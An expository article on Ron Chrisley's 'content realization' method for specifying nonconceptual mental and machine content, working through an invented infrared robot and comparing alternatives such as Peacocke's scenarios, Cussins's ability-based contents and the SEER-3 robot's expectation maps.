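# Content realization: specifying what a machine state represents by listing the states that realize it

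## Content, concepts and the limits of "that"-clauses

Content realization is a method for specifying what a mind or machine represents by listing the states and abilities that give it that content, instead of putting the content into a sentence. The philosopher Ron Chrisley named the method in 1995 and meant it for cases where ordinary description seems to fail. Infants, animals and robots may represent their surroundings in ways that no sentence quite captures, and so may adult humans when they look at a colour or find their way across a town. Gamez (2008) raised the same worry about machines in a survey of machine consciousness research, because human language evolved to describe human states and it is far from clear that it can describe the experiences of non-human systems, if they have any.

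The method is worth having only if sentences don't adequately specify what a machine state represents. Whether they do depends on what content is and how a sentence specifies it.

### Content and what carries it

A mental state has content when it represents the world as being some way. Suppose Bob believes that the dog is running. His belief is accurate if the dog is running and inaccurate if it isn't. Philosophers call the circumstances in which a state is accurate its accuracy conditions.

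Perceptual experiences have accuracy conditions too. In *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, the philosopher Michael Tye describes someone who sees an object whose facing surface looks red. The experience is accurate if and only if that particular surface is red. If the object were replaced by a perfect look-alike, or if the person hallucinated a red surface, everything would seem the same to them. The three experiences share a different accuracy condition, that there be a red surface in front of the perceiver. So one experience can have accuracy conditions at two levels. Tye admits in a footnote that the second condition is simplified, since a full statement would also mention the exact shade and the surface's slant, distance and position relative to the viewer.

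A mental state is distinct from its content. Bob's belief is a state of Bob, presumably of his brain, with a beginning, causes and effects. What he believes has no location in his head, and Ann can believe it too. Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* describes someone who updates a mental map of Boston after finding that a landmark is not where the map put it. One can describe the update as a change in the representation that carries the content (a marker moves) or as a change in the content itself (what the person takes the city to be like).

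Heck argues that we need contents because psychological explanation would disappear without them. We can explain why Bob ran across the room by saying that he believed his stuffed dinosaur was on the other side, without mentioning his neurons. Any scheme for specifying contents therefore has to separate beliefs that lead to different behaviour, so sorting them only into true and false is not enough. Giving every belief its own number would not be enough either, because the numbers would stand in no natural relation that matched the relation between, say, a belief and its negation.

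People usually specify a content with a "that"-clause. In *Sensory Augmentation, Synthetic Phenomenology and Interactive Empiricism* (2013), Chrisley gives the example "Bob believes that the dog is running". The verb gives the kind of state Bob is in, and the clause specifies the state's content by containing a sentence with that same content. Chrisley accepts that this works for explicit reasoning and logical thought.

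Replacing a word in a "that"-clause can change the content the clause specifies, even when both words name the same thing. Coriander and cilantro are the same herb, but someone may think that coriander is a spice without thinking that cilantro is, and Tye concludes that the two thoughts have different contents. Tye also notes that we sometimes count a report of someone's thought as true when the content of the clause is only similar enough to what the person thinks. Even for ordinary beliefs, then, a "that"-clause may be an approximation.

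The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* uses the term "conceptual constraint" for the principle that one should specify a thinker's content using only concepts that the thinker has. If I believe that my car is in the driveway, describing the same state of affairs in the vocabulary of particle physics gets my belief wrong, because I do not think of the car that way. The case for the constraint is that a specification should be as faithful as possible to how the thinker takes the world to be, which depends on the thinker's concepts.

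### Contents without concepts

Nonconceptual content is content that a subject can represent without having the concepts used to state it. Its defenders keep the demand for faithfulness but reject the dependence on concepts. Gareth Evans explicitly introduced the notion in 1982 to describe the information that perceptual systems supply. He seems to have thought this information was unconscious until a thinking, concept-using subject takes it up. Most later writers apply the idea directly to conscious experience.

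Much depends on what counts as a concept. Evans set a demanding standard with the generality constraint, under which someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. On this view, a concept is an ability one can reuse in other thoughts. Chrisley took a similar view in a summary of two lectures from 2010, describing conceptual content as articulable, recombinable, rational and deployable.

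The best-known argument for nonconceptual content starts from colour. Most people can tell apart two chips of very similar reds but have no concept of either shade. They judge both chips to be red, but their experiences are more specific. Evans asked whether anyone seriously believes that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart.

John McDowell does believe something like it. A person looking at a chip can think of its colour as "that shade", and there are as many of these demonstrative concepts as there are shades in view. Critics reply that a concept has to be available again after the sample has gone, and people cannot reliably recognise a shade they could easily discriminate a moment earlier. Some on McDowell's side drop this requirement. Heck's separate objection is that seeing the colour has to come first, because the experience explains how one can think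 "that shade", and so the concept cannot give the experience its content. Bill Brewer answers that having the experience just is entertaining a content with that concept in it, so neither has to cause the other. The colour argument does not settle the matter, but even if McDowell's reply succeeds, it shows only that people have concepts for every shade they see, not that they need them in order to see.

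A second argument comes from creatures that seem to have few concepts or none. The blog post *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* gives the example of an infant who crawls to a blue ball and grasps it. She apparently sees the ball but arguably has neither the concept of blue nor the concept of a ball. There is also experimental evidence. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon got infants used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees, then placed an object behind it. The infants looked with renewed interest when the screen seemed to pass through the object, as though they had expected it to stop. Psychologists explain this by crediting infants with a representation of solid objects that persist out of sight. If that representation works only within a specialised system for tracking objects, its parts cannot recombine freely with the rest of what the infant can think, so by Evans's standard it is not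 conceptual. Christopher Peacocke now regards this type of argument as the most important: if we share perceptual capacities with infants and animals, some of the content of our own experience is probably nonconceptual too.

The argument depends on the demanding standard for having a concept. Elizabeth Spelke, whose research on infants is central here, describes the same abilities as an early concept of an object. If having a concept of a ball only requires telling balls from other things and acting on them suitably, then any evidence that an infant represents a ball is also evidence that the infant has the concept.

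McDowell resists nonconceptual content mainly because experiences give us reasons for our beliefs, and he thinks that only something with conceptual content can be a reason. Heck agrees that experiences give reasons but denies that reasons have to be entirely conceptual. Chrisley's case for new methods therefore depends on a respectable but contested premise, that nonconceptual content exists.

### Do "that"-clauses fail?

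In *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994), Chrisley concluded that the usual specification by "that"-clauses will not work for nonconceptual contents and that some other means is necessary. One can set out the reasoning like this:

1. Some contents are nonconceptual.
2. A "that"-clause expresses a conceptual content.
3. So "that"-clauses fail to specify some contents, and those contents need another means of specification.

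Chrisley wanted the replacement for "that"-clauses to draw on the fact that contents belong to systems with bodies in an environment, which is why it involves robots. Others had already proposed alternatives to "that"-clauses. Peacocke specified the content of an experience by the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the experience accurate. *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity* (Cussins 1992) specified it by reference to embodiment.

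The problem is the second premise. Even if the words in a "that"-clause express concepts, they are the reporter's concepts, and nothing in the definition of nonconceptual content stops a reporter from having concepts that the subject lacks. In the usual version of the definition, which Tye sets out before criticising it, an experience has nonconceptual content if it has accuracy conditions and the subject need not possess the concepts used in a canonical specification of those conditions. This definition seems to presuppose a reporter who has those concepts, because there would be no such specification if nobody could specify the content in concepts.

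Scientists routinely report what a subject's states represent using concepts the subject lacks. David Marr's theory of vision includes early states that register zero-crossings, the points where a filtered image changes sign, which help to locate edges. Very few sighted people have the concept of a zero-crossing, but a vision scientist can still report that a certain state represents that there is a zero-crossing at a certain place. McDowell would call this content merely "as if". He doubts that such states have content at all, but this gives no reason to think that the report misdescribes their content if they do have it.

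A distinction that Heck drew in 2000 raises a further difficulty. On the state view, only the condition for being in a perceptual state is nonconceptual. A person can experience a surface as a particular shade without having a concept of that shade, but the content of the experience could be the same kind of thing that people believe. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. Heck points out that the colour argument supports at most the state view, because we can't infer what kind of content an experience has from the fact that the perceiver can have it without certain concepts. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* makes a similar point with an analogy. You need an address to open a German bank account, but you can't learn from the address what kind of thing the account is or what is in it.

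If the state view is right, premise 2 does not help Chrisley. Tye observes that, on the usual definition, the nonconceptual content of one person's experience may also be the content of another person's thought. It may even be the content of a thought the first person has, provided she could lose the relevant concepts and still have the experience. A "that"-clause that specifies the thought would then also specify the experience. Theories that identify a content with a set of possible worlds, such as Robert Stalnaker's, are a bigger problem for the premise. On these theories, no content has concepts as parts, not even the content of Bob's belief about the dog, yet "that"-clauses specify contents without difficulty.

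A state could also have propositional form without having conceptual content. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) cites Neil Sinhababu's warning against inferring conceptual content from propositional form, and suggests that states with propositional form and nonconceptual content would help us say what animals think. A "that"-clause would at least match the form of such states.

Some defenders of the content view think the state view cannot stand alone. José Luis Bermúdez asks why believing something should require concepts when perceiving it does not, if the two states have the same sort of content. Answering that beliefs and perceptions play different roles in the mind only raises the question of why one role requires concepts and the other doesn't. Josefa Toribio argues more directly that a specification has to be faithful to how the creature takes the world to be. Since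 that depends on the creature's cognitive capacities, she concludes that it is a mistake to attribute conceptual contents to a creature without conceptual capacities. A possible-worlds theorist will reject the first step, but it is the one that matters for Chrisley, because it suggests what even a true sentence might leave out.

A viewer can see a square rotated by 45 degrees as a tilted square or as an upright diamond. The space in front of her is the same either way, and "She sees that there is a four-sided figure with equal sides and right angles, one corner pointing up" is correct in both cases. So a sentence can describe both the scene and her experience accurately at that level of detail without specifying which way she sees the figure.

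This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a true description of the scene is enough, but a better sentence may still specify the content. Peacocke explains the difference by the symmetry the viewer perceives. When she sees a square, she perceives symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides, and when she sees a diamond, about the lines that bisect its angles. Tye says she also represents the figure as upright in one case and tilted in the other. Both proposals are in plain English, and both use concepts the viewer may not have.

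Heck's treatment of mental maps is more useful to Chrisley because it concerns how a content is structured. Suppose a very long sentence stated the content of someone's mental map of Boston by listing every spatial relation on it. Its clauses would have to come in some order, which the map lacks. The sentence would also have a negation, whereas no map is the negation of another. Moving one landmark is a single change to the map, but it would change many of the clauses together. The sentence could be true in every detail without its structure helping to explain how the person navigates. Heck thinks visual experience is similar, but stresses that this is an empirical question. More recently, *Mapping content* (Schwartz and Fresco, 2025) argues on empirical grounds that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate are nonconceptual, unlike beliefs and desires.

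Heck proposes that the content of a map is a spatial distribution, roughly a geometrical arrangement. Heck explains this in words, and a geometer could write down such a distribution in coordinates. But if Heck is right, no sentence can express that content with the same structure the content has. This seems the best version of premise 2. To specify a content is to identify it for someone else, and a sentence can do that by expressing the content or by describing it from outside. Chrisley's argument counts against expressing the content but does not rule out describing it in the theorist's own concepts, so "will not work" is too strong if it covers both.

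How much the weaker result matters depends on the system. For a person looking at a tilted square, a few more words may be enough. *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* (Chrisley and Holland 1994) presents a harder case, a neural network that learned the spatial structure of a simple world. The paper uses the network to study representations that come before a fully objective understanding of space. Saying that such a network represents that a wall lies north of it would attribute to it an idea of north, and of places that stay put when it moves, and it may have neither. One could keep qualifying the sentence, but content realization instead describes what in the network gives it the representation. Its lists are also in words, but the words describe the system that has the content, and the reader has to work out from them how the world is for that system.

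## Content realization defined: what goes on the list and what the list must do

Content realization specifies a content with a list of "perceptual, computational, and/or robotic states and/or abilities". To belong on the list, these items have to "realize the possession" of the content in question. Chrisley gives this definition in a single clause on page 156 of *Taking embodiment seriously*, a chapter dated 1994 in some catalogues and 1995 in Chrisley's later papers. Gamez (2008) quotes it in *Progress in machine consciousness* and also mentions ability instantiation and self instantiation, which come from the same chapter, but gives no example of such a list.

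The mixture of items on the list reflects Chrisley's view that explaining behaviour by nonconceptual contents requires understanding computational and robotic systems that act in real time and real space. Chrisley objected that crediting an infant with an adult's content would neither predict nor explain what the infant does.

Chrisley returned to the problem in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Non-conceptual psychological explanation*, which takes the infant's understanding of hidden objects as its running example. The thesis compares several ways of specifying nonconceptual content and argues that a successful one must use computational concepts. The problem came up again in 2005, when Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance discussed the idea that "artefacts-in-an-environment" might have states that serve to specify the conscious states they embody. Their paper, *Next-generation approaches to machine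 consciousness*, traces this idea to the chapter. This version is narrower than the chapter's in that it covers only conscious states, but it also includes the machine's surroundings.

### Referring to a content

Gamez describes the content as "referred to" by the list. The phrase "what Bob believes about the dog" refers to the content of Bob's belief without expressing it, and someone can use the phrase correctly without knowing what Bob believes.

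The verb "refer" comes from Gamez, not from the quoted definition, but it fits Chrisley's later work. In *Robotic Specification of the Non-Conceptual Content of Visual Experience* (2007), Chrisley and Joel Parthemore cite the chapter and start from the observation that ordinary language specifies a content by expressing it.

A realizer list therefore works like the description "the content that a system has in virtue of these states and abilities". The words on the list refer to sensors, registers and wheels, so it doesn't matter that the robot has no concept of a sensor or a register.

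A description can refer to a content without telling us anything about it. "Whatever the robot represents at noon" does this, provided the robot represents exactly one thing at noon. A realizer list is more useful because it shows what brings the robot into the state and what the robot then does. But a description fails to refer when more than one thing fits it, so if the robot has two contents in virtue of the listed items, "the content that it has in virtue of these" specifies neither.

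### The definition applied to a small robot

Take an invented robot with two wheels, each driven by its own motor. It has an infrared sensor on the left and another on the right, and each gives a reading from 0 to 255 that rises as a surface gets nearer. It also has a bump switch at the front and a one-byte memory register. Its program runs many times a second and follows these rules:

- If the left reading is above 200 and the right reading is below 100, write 1 in the register.
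- If the right reading is above 200 and the left reading is below 100, write 2.
- If both readings are below 100, write 0.
- In every other case, leave the register as it is.
- While the register holds 1, run the left motor faster than the right, which turns the robot to the right. While it holds 2, do the opposite. While it holds 0, run both motors at the same speed.
- If the bump switch closes, back up and then turn right, whatever the register holds.

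Suppose that this robot can represent that there is something close on its left. A list for that content might have four entries:

- Perceptual state: the left reading is above 200 and the right reading is below 100.
- Computational state: the register holds 1.
- Robotic state: the left motor is running faster than the right.
- Robotic ability: when the register holds 1, the robot can turn away from a surface on its left.

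The perceptual entry gives the sensors' readings. Describing the perceptual state as "the robot senses something on its left" would use the content the list is meant to specify, and would not help a reader who doubted that the sentence captured the robot's content.

Perceptual entries are often not enough to specify what a state represents. In the simulation that Chrisley and Holland used, an agent moved around a grid of 81 cells, and each cell gave it a four-bit sensation. There are only 16 such sensations, so at least one must have occurred in six or more cells. An entry that gave only the agent's current sensation would not show which of those cells the agent represented itself as being in. Chrisley and Holland withheld the current sensation from the network that predicted what the agent would sense next, so that it had to rely on its internal codes for places.

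Those codes are computational states, which we identify by their role in a process. The program writes a 1 in our robot's register when the left reading is high, and turns the robot right while the 1 is there. The register might hold the 1 as an electric charge or in some other physical form, but the entry on the list would be the same because it depends on how the program uses the 1. Hilary Putnam and John Searle have questioned whether computational explanations in cognitive science are coherent, and Chrisley defends them in a chapter of the thesis. Realizer lists need some defence of this kind, because if we could choose whether to describe a circuit as holding a 1, we could also choose whether the robot satisfied the list.

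Because the definition uses "and/or", a list with no computational entries still counts as content realization. Chrisley's argument in the thesis is more demanding. If a successful specification must use computational concepts, a list of only sensor readings and wheel speeds would fit the definition but fail to specify the content.

"Robotic" is the least clear of the three adjectives. It most naturally covers the body and its movements, such as the motor speeds and the bump switch. The 2005 phrase about artefacts in an environment suggests that the surroundings might belong on the list too. But suppose we added "there is a surface within five centimetres of the left sensor" as a requirement for having the content. If someone shines an infrared lamp at the left sensor in an empty room, the reading goes up, the program writes a 1, and the robot turns away from nothing. We would like to say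 that the robot wrongly represents something close on its left, but on the enlarged list it doesn't represent this, because there is no surface. A list that requires the content to be true makes error impossible, so the surroundings can only be included less directly, for instance as the kind of place in which the robot normally operates.

The difference between states and abilities matters because they can last for different lengths of time. The register holds a 1 for perhaps a second, but the robot has the ability to turn away from surfaces on its left all day, even in the middle of an empty floor. So the ability alone can't make it true that the robot represents something on its left now. This is less of a problem for beliefs, which people keep while they sleep. An ability can be part of what realizes a perceptual content that comes and goes, but a state has to be there as well.

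The ability still matters. If we unplugged both motors and disconnected the register from everything else, a 1 in the register would have no consequences, and there would be little reason to think that it represented anything. The same point applies to Chrisley and Holland's network, whose code for the agent's current location is a pattern of real-valued activity over five units. One part of the network, T, turns a location code and a move into a new location code. Another part, D, turns a location code into a predicted sensation. If *a* is the code for where the agent is, the network predicts what the agent would sense after going north and then east by computing D(T(T(*a*, north), east)). The five activity levels represent a place, if at all, only because the network can use them to predict what is where.

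Finally, the items realize the *possession* of the content. The list describes what makes a particular system, or range of systems, have that content. What the robot represents, that there is something close on its left, isn't located in the robot, just as what Bob believes isn't located in Bob's head. Another robot with quite different parts could represent the same thing. The list must also leave out things that merely lead up to the robot having the content, such as a person putting a box down beside it.

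### Working together or each alone

The definition doesn't specify whether the states and abilities that "realize the possession" of a content do so jointly or individually. They could do so only together, as players make up a team, or each could be enough alone, as any one of several coins may open a locker.

On the joint reading, the entries on the list realize the content together, while on the alternative reading each entry is enough by itself. The two readings lead to very different verdicts about the same robot. The table leaves out the ability, which the robot has throughout, and applies the other three entries at four moments.

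| Moment | Left, right reading | Register | Faster motor | Does the robot have the content on the joint reading? | On the alternative reading? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A surface has just come near, and the program has not yet run | 220, 60 | 0 | neither | no | yes |
| The turn begins | 220, 60 | 1 | left | yes | yes |
| The turn is nearly over | 150, 60 | 1 | left | no | yes |
| The robot turns after hitting a thin pole that both sensors missed | 20, 20 | 0 | left | no | yes |

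The alternative reading is clearly wrong about the pole. The left motor runs faster because of the bump rule, and nothing in the robot detects anything on its left. The joint reading handles the pole better but seems too strict near the end of the turn. By then the left sensor reading has dropped to 150, but the register still holds the 1 and the robot is still turning away from the surface. If the robot ever represents something close on its left, it plausibly does so then.

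So these entries suit the joint reading better, but the joint list describes only one way of having the content. Someone who wanted an alternative list would have to write fuller entries, such as:

- The left reading is above 200, the right reading is below 100, the register holds 1, and the robot is turning right and can turn away from a surface on its left.
- The left reading is between 100 and 200, the right reading is below 100, and the rest is as before.
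- The left reading is above 200, the right reading is below 100 and the register holds 1, but someone has switched off the motors.

Each entry is now a combination that is supposed to be enough by itself. Writing the list this way exposes disagreements. Someone who thinks content depends on what a body can do may reject the entry with the motors off, while someone who thinks the register is what matters will keep it.

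It is hard to tell which reading Chrisley intended. The chapter's theme, that contents belong to whole systems with bodies in an environment, favours the joint reading. The word "realize" favours the other reading, because philosophers of mind commonly use it for states that are each sufficient for a mental state, as when they say that pain has one realizer in humans and another in octopuses.

A general method needs both joint and alternative lists. In Chrisley and Holland's network, a location code realizes a content only together with T and D. But the network typically uses a different code each time the agent returns to the same cell, so a list for "I am in this cell" would need many entries, each combining a code with the abilities that give the code its use. An alternative list can handle this if each entry is a joint combination. A simple joint list is then the special case with one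 entry.

### Soundness, completeness and discrimination

The following three demands are a reconstruction of what a list would need to specify a content without error, omission or ambiguity. Neither the quoted definition nor Gamez's summary sets a standard for the list.

The definition applies to a fixed range of systems, such as all robots built and programmed like the one above. A realizer of the content C is a state, an ability or a combination of these that is enough for a system to have C. Let R(C) be the set of all realizers of C within that range, and let L be a list on the alternative reading. An entry that gives a range of readings stands for every exact case it covers, so "left above 200 and right below 100" stands for 5,500 pairs of readings. Rewording an entry does not add a new one.

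- L is sound if every entry on L is in R(C). In symbols, L ⊆ R(C).
- L is complete if every member of R(C) is on L. In symbols, R(C) ⊆ L.
- Lists discriminate if R(C) = R(D) only when C = D. In other words, no two different contents have exactly the same realizers.

A list is unsound if it includes a wrong entry and incomplete if it omits a right one. The entry "the left motor is running faster than the right" makes a list unsound, because it can also be true after the robot hits a pole. Leaving out the end of the turn makes a list incomplete, if the robot still has the content then. Each demand is trivial to meet alone, since an empty list is sound and a list of everything the robot could possibly do is complete. Only R(C) meets both.

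Chrisley and Holland's definition of "systematic" representation has a similar structure. A system represents a place systematically if it has a code that it uses only for that place and can use whenever it needs to represent that place. For their network, this means the code is active when, and only when, the agent is there. Using the code for nowhere else resembles soundness, and having it available on every visit resembles completeness. The comparison is inexact because their definition relates codes to places, while a realizer list relates states to contents. If the network had a systematic code for a cell, the list could be short, since one entry might cover every visit.

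Chrisley and Holland treat systematicity as a matter of degree and doubt that their network could ever achieve it fully. Its codes vary continuously, so they count two codes as the same when the network uses them in very similar ways. If there is no sharp line between codes that are similar enough and codes that aren't, R(C) has no sharp boundary either, and a list of realizers can be complete only up to some standard of similarity.

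Discrimination differs from soundness and completeness because it compares the realizers of one content with those of another. A list can be sound and complete and still fail to discriminate. Suppose a system has three possible states, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two different contents, C and D. States *x* and *y* each realize both contents, and *z* realizes neither. The list {*x*, *y*} is sound for C, since both entries realize C, and complete for C, since nothing else does. But it is also sound and complete for D, so someone who knew everything about the system's states still couldn't tell from the list whether it was meant to specify C or D.

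Editing the list won't distinguish C from D, because they have the same realizers. Adding *z* would make the list unsound, and removing *x* or *y* would make it incomplete. The small robot may well have this problem, since its list seems to fit "there is strong infrared light on the left" as well as it fits "there is something close on the left".

Widening the range of systems can sometimes distinguish the two contents. A robot with sonar might represent that something is close on its left without representing anything about infrared light. If we included such robots, the content about closeness would have realizers that the content about light lacks. But the list for closeness would be harder to complete, because it would also have to cover sonar robots.

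Two contents can share some realizers but not all. Whatever makes the robot represent that something is close on its left may also make it represent that something is close. But the robot can also represent that something is close when the surface is on its right, so that content has additional realizers. The complete lists therefore differ, even though the longer one includes every entry on the shorter one.

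This makes completeness important. A list that contains only left-hand cases is sound for both contents, so a reader has to know that nothing is missing to conclude that it specifies "something close on the left". Simple joint lists are especially prone to this problem because each describes a single combination, and one combination may give a system several contents.

A list doesn't have to be complete to specify a content. If some entry on a sound list realizes C and no other content, then C is the only content for which the list is sound, and the other realizers can be left out. Similarly, "the woman in the red hat" is enough to pick someone out if only one woman is wearing a red hat. But this requires a realizer that belongs to that content alone, and "something close on the left" has none if every state that realizes it also realizes "something close".

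## Other ways to specify the same content: abilities, oneself, surrounding space and pictures

Instead of listing realizers, someone could specify what the small wheeled robot represents by letting another person watch it, pointing to something in their own experience, describing the space around the robot, or drawing a picture. Chrisley proposed two of these methods in the same chapter as content realization, and Peacocke and Cussins had already worked out others. Pictures came later, with a real robot. A useful test of each method is whether it can distinguish "something close on the left" from "something close". A realizer list could do this only if it was complete or included a realizer that belonged to only one content.

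### Showing a system that has the abilities

Ability instantiation specifies a content by building or demonstrating a system with the abilities involved in having that content. In a doctoral thesis, Gamez (2008) describes these as the abilities involved in "entertaining the concept", which is an odd phrase for a method meant for nonconceptual content. To specify the wheeled robot's content, we put the robot on the floor, place a box beside its left sensor and let people watch it turn right. Anyone who can't visit can build another robot from the same parts and load the same program.

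Showing someone the robot avoids having to decide which states to list, because every state and ability that realizes the content in that robot is there, whether or not anyone has identified it. Observers can also try things the list's author never thought of, such as putting a thin pole between the two sensors. These advantages matter more as systems get larger. The location codes in Chrisley and Holland's network are sets of five numbers that are hard to interpret on paper, but anyone can run a copy of the network and see what it predicts to the north.

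But a working robot shows too much. While it turns away from the box, it represents both that something is close on its left and that something is close. It also has a colour and a weight, and its motors hum. A tailor's swatch works as a sample because customers know that the weave matters and the size doesn't, but there is no such convention for robots. The demonstrator could tell people to watch the left sensor and the register, but they would then be starting a realizer list.

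A demonstration also covers only a few cases. After seeing the robot avoid five boxes and a hand, observers still can't tell whether an infrared lamp would have the same effect. In a room full of infrared lamps, an exact copy of the robot would have the same abilities, but we might hesitate to say that it represented surfaces. So the demonstration has to include a suitable environment, and someone has to judge which environment is suitable.

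### Pointing to one's own case

Gamez describes two forms of self instantiation, in which people specify a content by pointing to states of themselves, or of the environment, that are linked to the presence of that content in them. Suppose a woman in a dark corridor senses a wall near her left shoulder but can't put into words exactly how it seems to her. She can point to the way she is leaning, or to a scan of her brain, and say that she means the content she has when she is like that. She can also point to the wall and say that she means the content she has when she stands there. People often point to the environment in this way, for instance when they hand someone a piece of fruit and say "it tastes like this".

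The states she points to only need to be linked to the content. The wall doesn't realize anything in her, but it helps identify what she represents on this occasion. So self instantiation can use the surroundings and still allow for error, because she could have the same content another time while hallucinating a wall. A realizer list that required a real surface would make such an error impossible. She also doesn't need to know what realizes her content. For a particular shade of red, this is a great advantage over a list, because nobody today could write the list.

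But she can specify only contents that she has. To apply the method to the wheeled robot, she would have to say that it represents what she represents when she stands by the wall. She takes the wall to be solid, to continue behind her and to stay there after she leaves, but the robot has one byte of memory, which goes back to 0 once both sensor readings are low.

Gamez illustrates the same difficulty with Wordsworth's daffodils. An adult looking at a field of them sees flowers at places in a single three-dimensional space. An infant may not see the flowers as things that still exist when hidden. An adult who points at the field and says "the infant sees this" credits the infant with too much. For a machine that detects X-rays, there isn't even a rough human equivalent to point to.

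Gamez says that self instantiation, like Chrisley's other methods, depends to some extent on a precise specification of the states involved. The phrase "when I am leaning like this" helps a listener only if they know which features of the lean matter.

### Filling the space around the subject

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke proposed specifying the content of an experience by the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the experience accurate. We first choose an origin and axes based on the perceiver's body, such as the centre of the chest and the directions forward, left and up. Then, for each point at a given distance and direction from the origin, we state whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour, texture, slant and so on. This gives one way of filling the space. Because nobody perceives with perfect precision, the content allows a range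 of ways. Peacocke calls this kind of content a scenario. A perceiver can have an experience with this content without having the concepts of distance and direction that the theorist needs to describe it.

For a content C, let W(C) be the set of ways of filling the space that the scenario allows, and let *f* be the way the space is actually filled at the time. The experience is accurate if and only if *f* is in W(C). We can put the origin at the centre of the wheeled robot and write:

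- W(something close on the left) = all the ways that put a surface within five centimetres of the left sensor.
- W(something close) = all the ways that put a surface within five centimetres of either sensor.

The first set is only part of the second, so scenarios can distinguish these contents in a line each, without our having to find every realizer. They also handle error easily. When someone shines an infrared lamp at the robot in an empty room, the space on its left contains no surface, so *f* isn't in the first set and the robot misrepresents its surroundings. A robot with sonar could have the same scenario even though its realizers were quite different.

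However, nothing in the robot determines the figure of five centimetres. A white surface reflects more infrared light than a black one, so a reading of 200 might come from a white wall eight centimetres away or a black one at three. We could replace the distance with "close enough, given its colour, to produce a reading above 200", but then we would be specifying the scenario by a realizer. We could also write a scenario about infrared light instead of surfaces. Peacocke's method lets us state clearly either a scenario about surfaces or one about infrared light, but to choose between them we have to look at the robot and the places where it operates. A realizer list supplies some of that evidence, so the two methods work together better than their rivalry suggests.

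The tilted square has the same scenario whether the viewer sees it as a square or as a diamond. To capture the difference, Peacocke added a layer of content, which he called protopropositional, that represents things as having properties such as symmetry about a certain line. The perceiver still doesn't need a concept of symmetry.

We labelled one direction on the axes "left", but it isn't obvious what makes it left for the robot and not just for us. The natural answer is that the robot turns the other way when something is there.

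### Abilities as a guide to how things seem

Evans connected hearing a sound on one's left with being ready to turn or reach to the left. Cussins later proposed that we can specify some contents by the abilities to act that they make available. He gives the example of riding a motorcycle too fast through London and being asked by a police officer whether he knew his speed. He knew it in one way, from how the road felt and how he could steer round things, but he couldn't have given it in miles per hour. A specification in miles per hour would be correct about the motorcycle but would miss how the rider experienced its speed.

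Applied to the wheeled robot, the method gives something like "this is a situation for turning right". The ability to turn away was also on the realizer list, where it helped make it true that the robot had the content. Cussins instead uses the ability to show how the world is for the robot. Ability instantiation differs from both because it exhibits an ability and leaves the observer to make sense of it.

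This seems to fit the robot better than a scenario does in one respect. The robot has no use for the difference between a surface and a patch of infrared light, or between five centimetres and six. It only has something to turn away from, so we don't have to choose which of these it represents.

Specifying content by abilities makes error harder to explain, though. When the robot turns away from the lamp, it exercises its ability well and hits nothing. If its content is only that this is a situation for turning right, it's hard to see what the robot got wrong. We could say that the ability is for avoiding collisions and that there was no collision to avoid, but this brings surfaces back into the specification. Cussins accepts that contents of this kind guide activity well or badly before they are true or false. Someone who defines content by accuracy conditions, as this report does, will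 want to know how to get from guiding activity well or badly to being true or false.

Sudden paralysis is another difficulty, since a paralysed person can still hear a sound on her left. Cussins could reply that she still knows which way she would turn, although her body doesn't obey. That is plausible for her, but if we switch off the wheeled robot's motors, all that remains is a 1 in its register. An author of a realizer list can decide whether to include this case, whereas a specification by abilities seems to rule it out from the start.

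### SEER-3 and the picture of a robot's view

In *Robotic Specification of the Non-Conceptual Content of Visual Experience*, Chrisley and Parthemore proposed using a robot to make pictures that specify visual content. Their system, SEER-3, ran on an Aibo ERS-7, a dog-shaped Sony robot that moves its camera by moving its head. The name echoes that of an earlier project on robots that keep learning and adapting. In *The SEER Project*, Chrisley and Morse contrasted that work with approaches that need symbolic representations designed in advance.

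SEER-3 draws on the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, which holds that perceiving is a way of exploring the world and that what we experience depends on our grasp of how our sensations would change if we moved. Parthemore, in *From a Sensorimotor to a Sensorimotor++ Account of Embodied Conceptual Cognition* (2014), quotes their example of holding a bottle. You may be getting very little sensation from the bottle at a given moment, yet you feel that you are holding a bottle because your brain is ready for the changes in sensation that would come if you slid your fingers along the glass.

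Calì (2022), in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, explains how the robot applies this idea to seeing. The robot stands still and scans part of the room by turning its head. Like a human eye, it sees most sharply in a central area of its view. The program decides where to look next based on the current input and what it expects to sense after a given head movement. It also detects changes in the input and checks whether they fit its earlier expectations and whether they affect part or all of the view. According to Gamez, the robot starts with no expectations and builds them up as it looks around.

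SEER-3 turns all this into a map. Each mark's position shows how far the robot would have to turn its head, horizontally and vertically, to centre its view on that place. The mark shows the colour the robot expects there and can encode other information, such as how light the colour is. Calì describes the value at each place as the sum of sensation and expectation, so the map includes places the robot isn't currently looking at if it has expectations about them.

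Suppose the robot faces a white wall, with a red ball 20 degrees to the left and 10 degrees up. For simplicity, assume the robot registers only the centre of its view.

| What happens | Centre of the view | Mark straight ahead | Mark at 20° left, 10° up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot looks straight ahead | white | white | none |
| It turns its head to the ball | red | white | red |
| It looks straight ahead again | white | white | red |
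| Someone takes the ball away | white | white | red |
| The robot turns its head back to where the ball was | white | white | white |

In the fourth row, the map still shows a ball that has gone. People make a similar mistake in change blindness, when they fail to notice a large change in a scene, often because a flicker or an eye movement hides the moment it happens. Gamez reports that Chrisley and Parthemore used the map to evaluate how the sensorimotor theory interprets change blindness. They also used it to examine why our experience seems coloured all the way to the edges, although the eye's colour receptors are concentrated near the centre.

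According to one popular explanation, which Nautilus attributes to perceptual psychologists, the mind fills in the outer parts of the scene with what it expects to be there. On the sensorimotor theory, nothing has to be filled in, because being ready to find red in a place is already part of experiencing red there. SEER-3's map would have a red mark in the same place on either account, so it illustrates the sensorimotor theory but isn't evidence for it over filling in.

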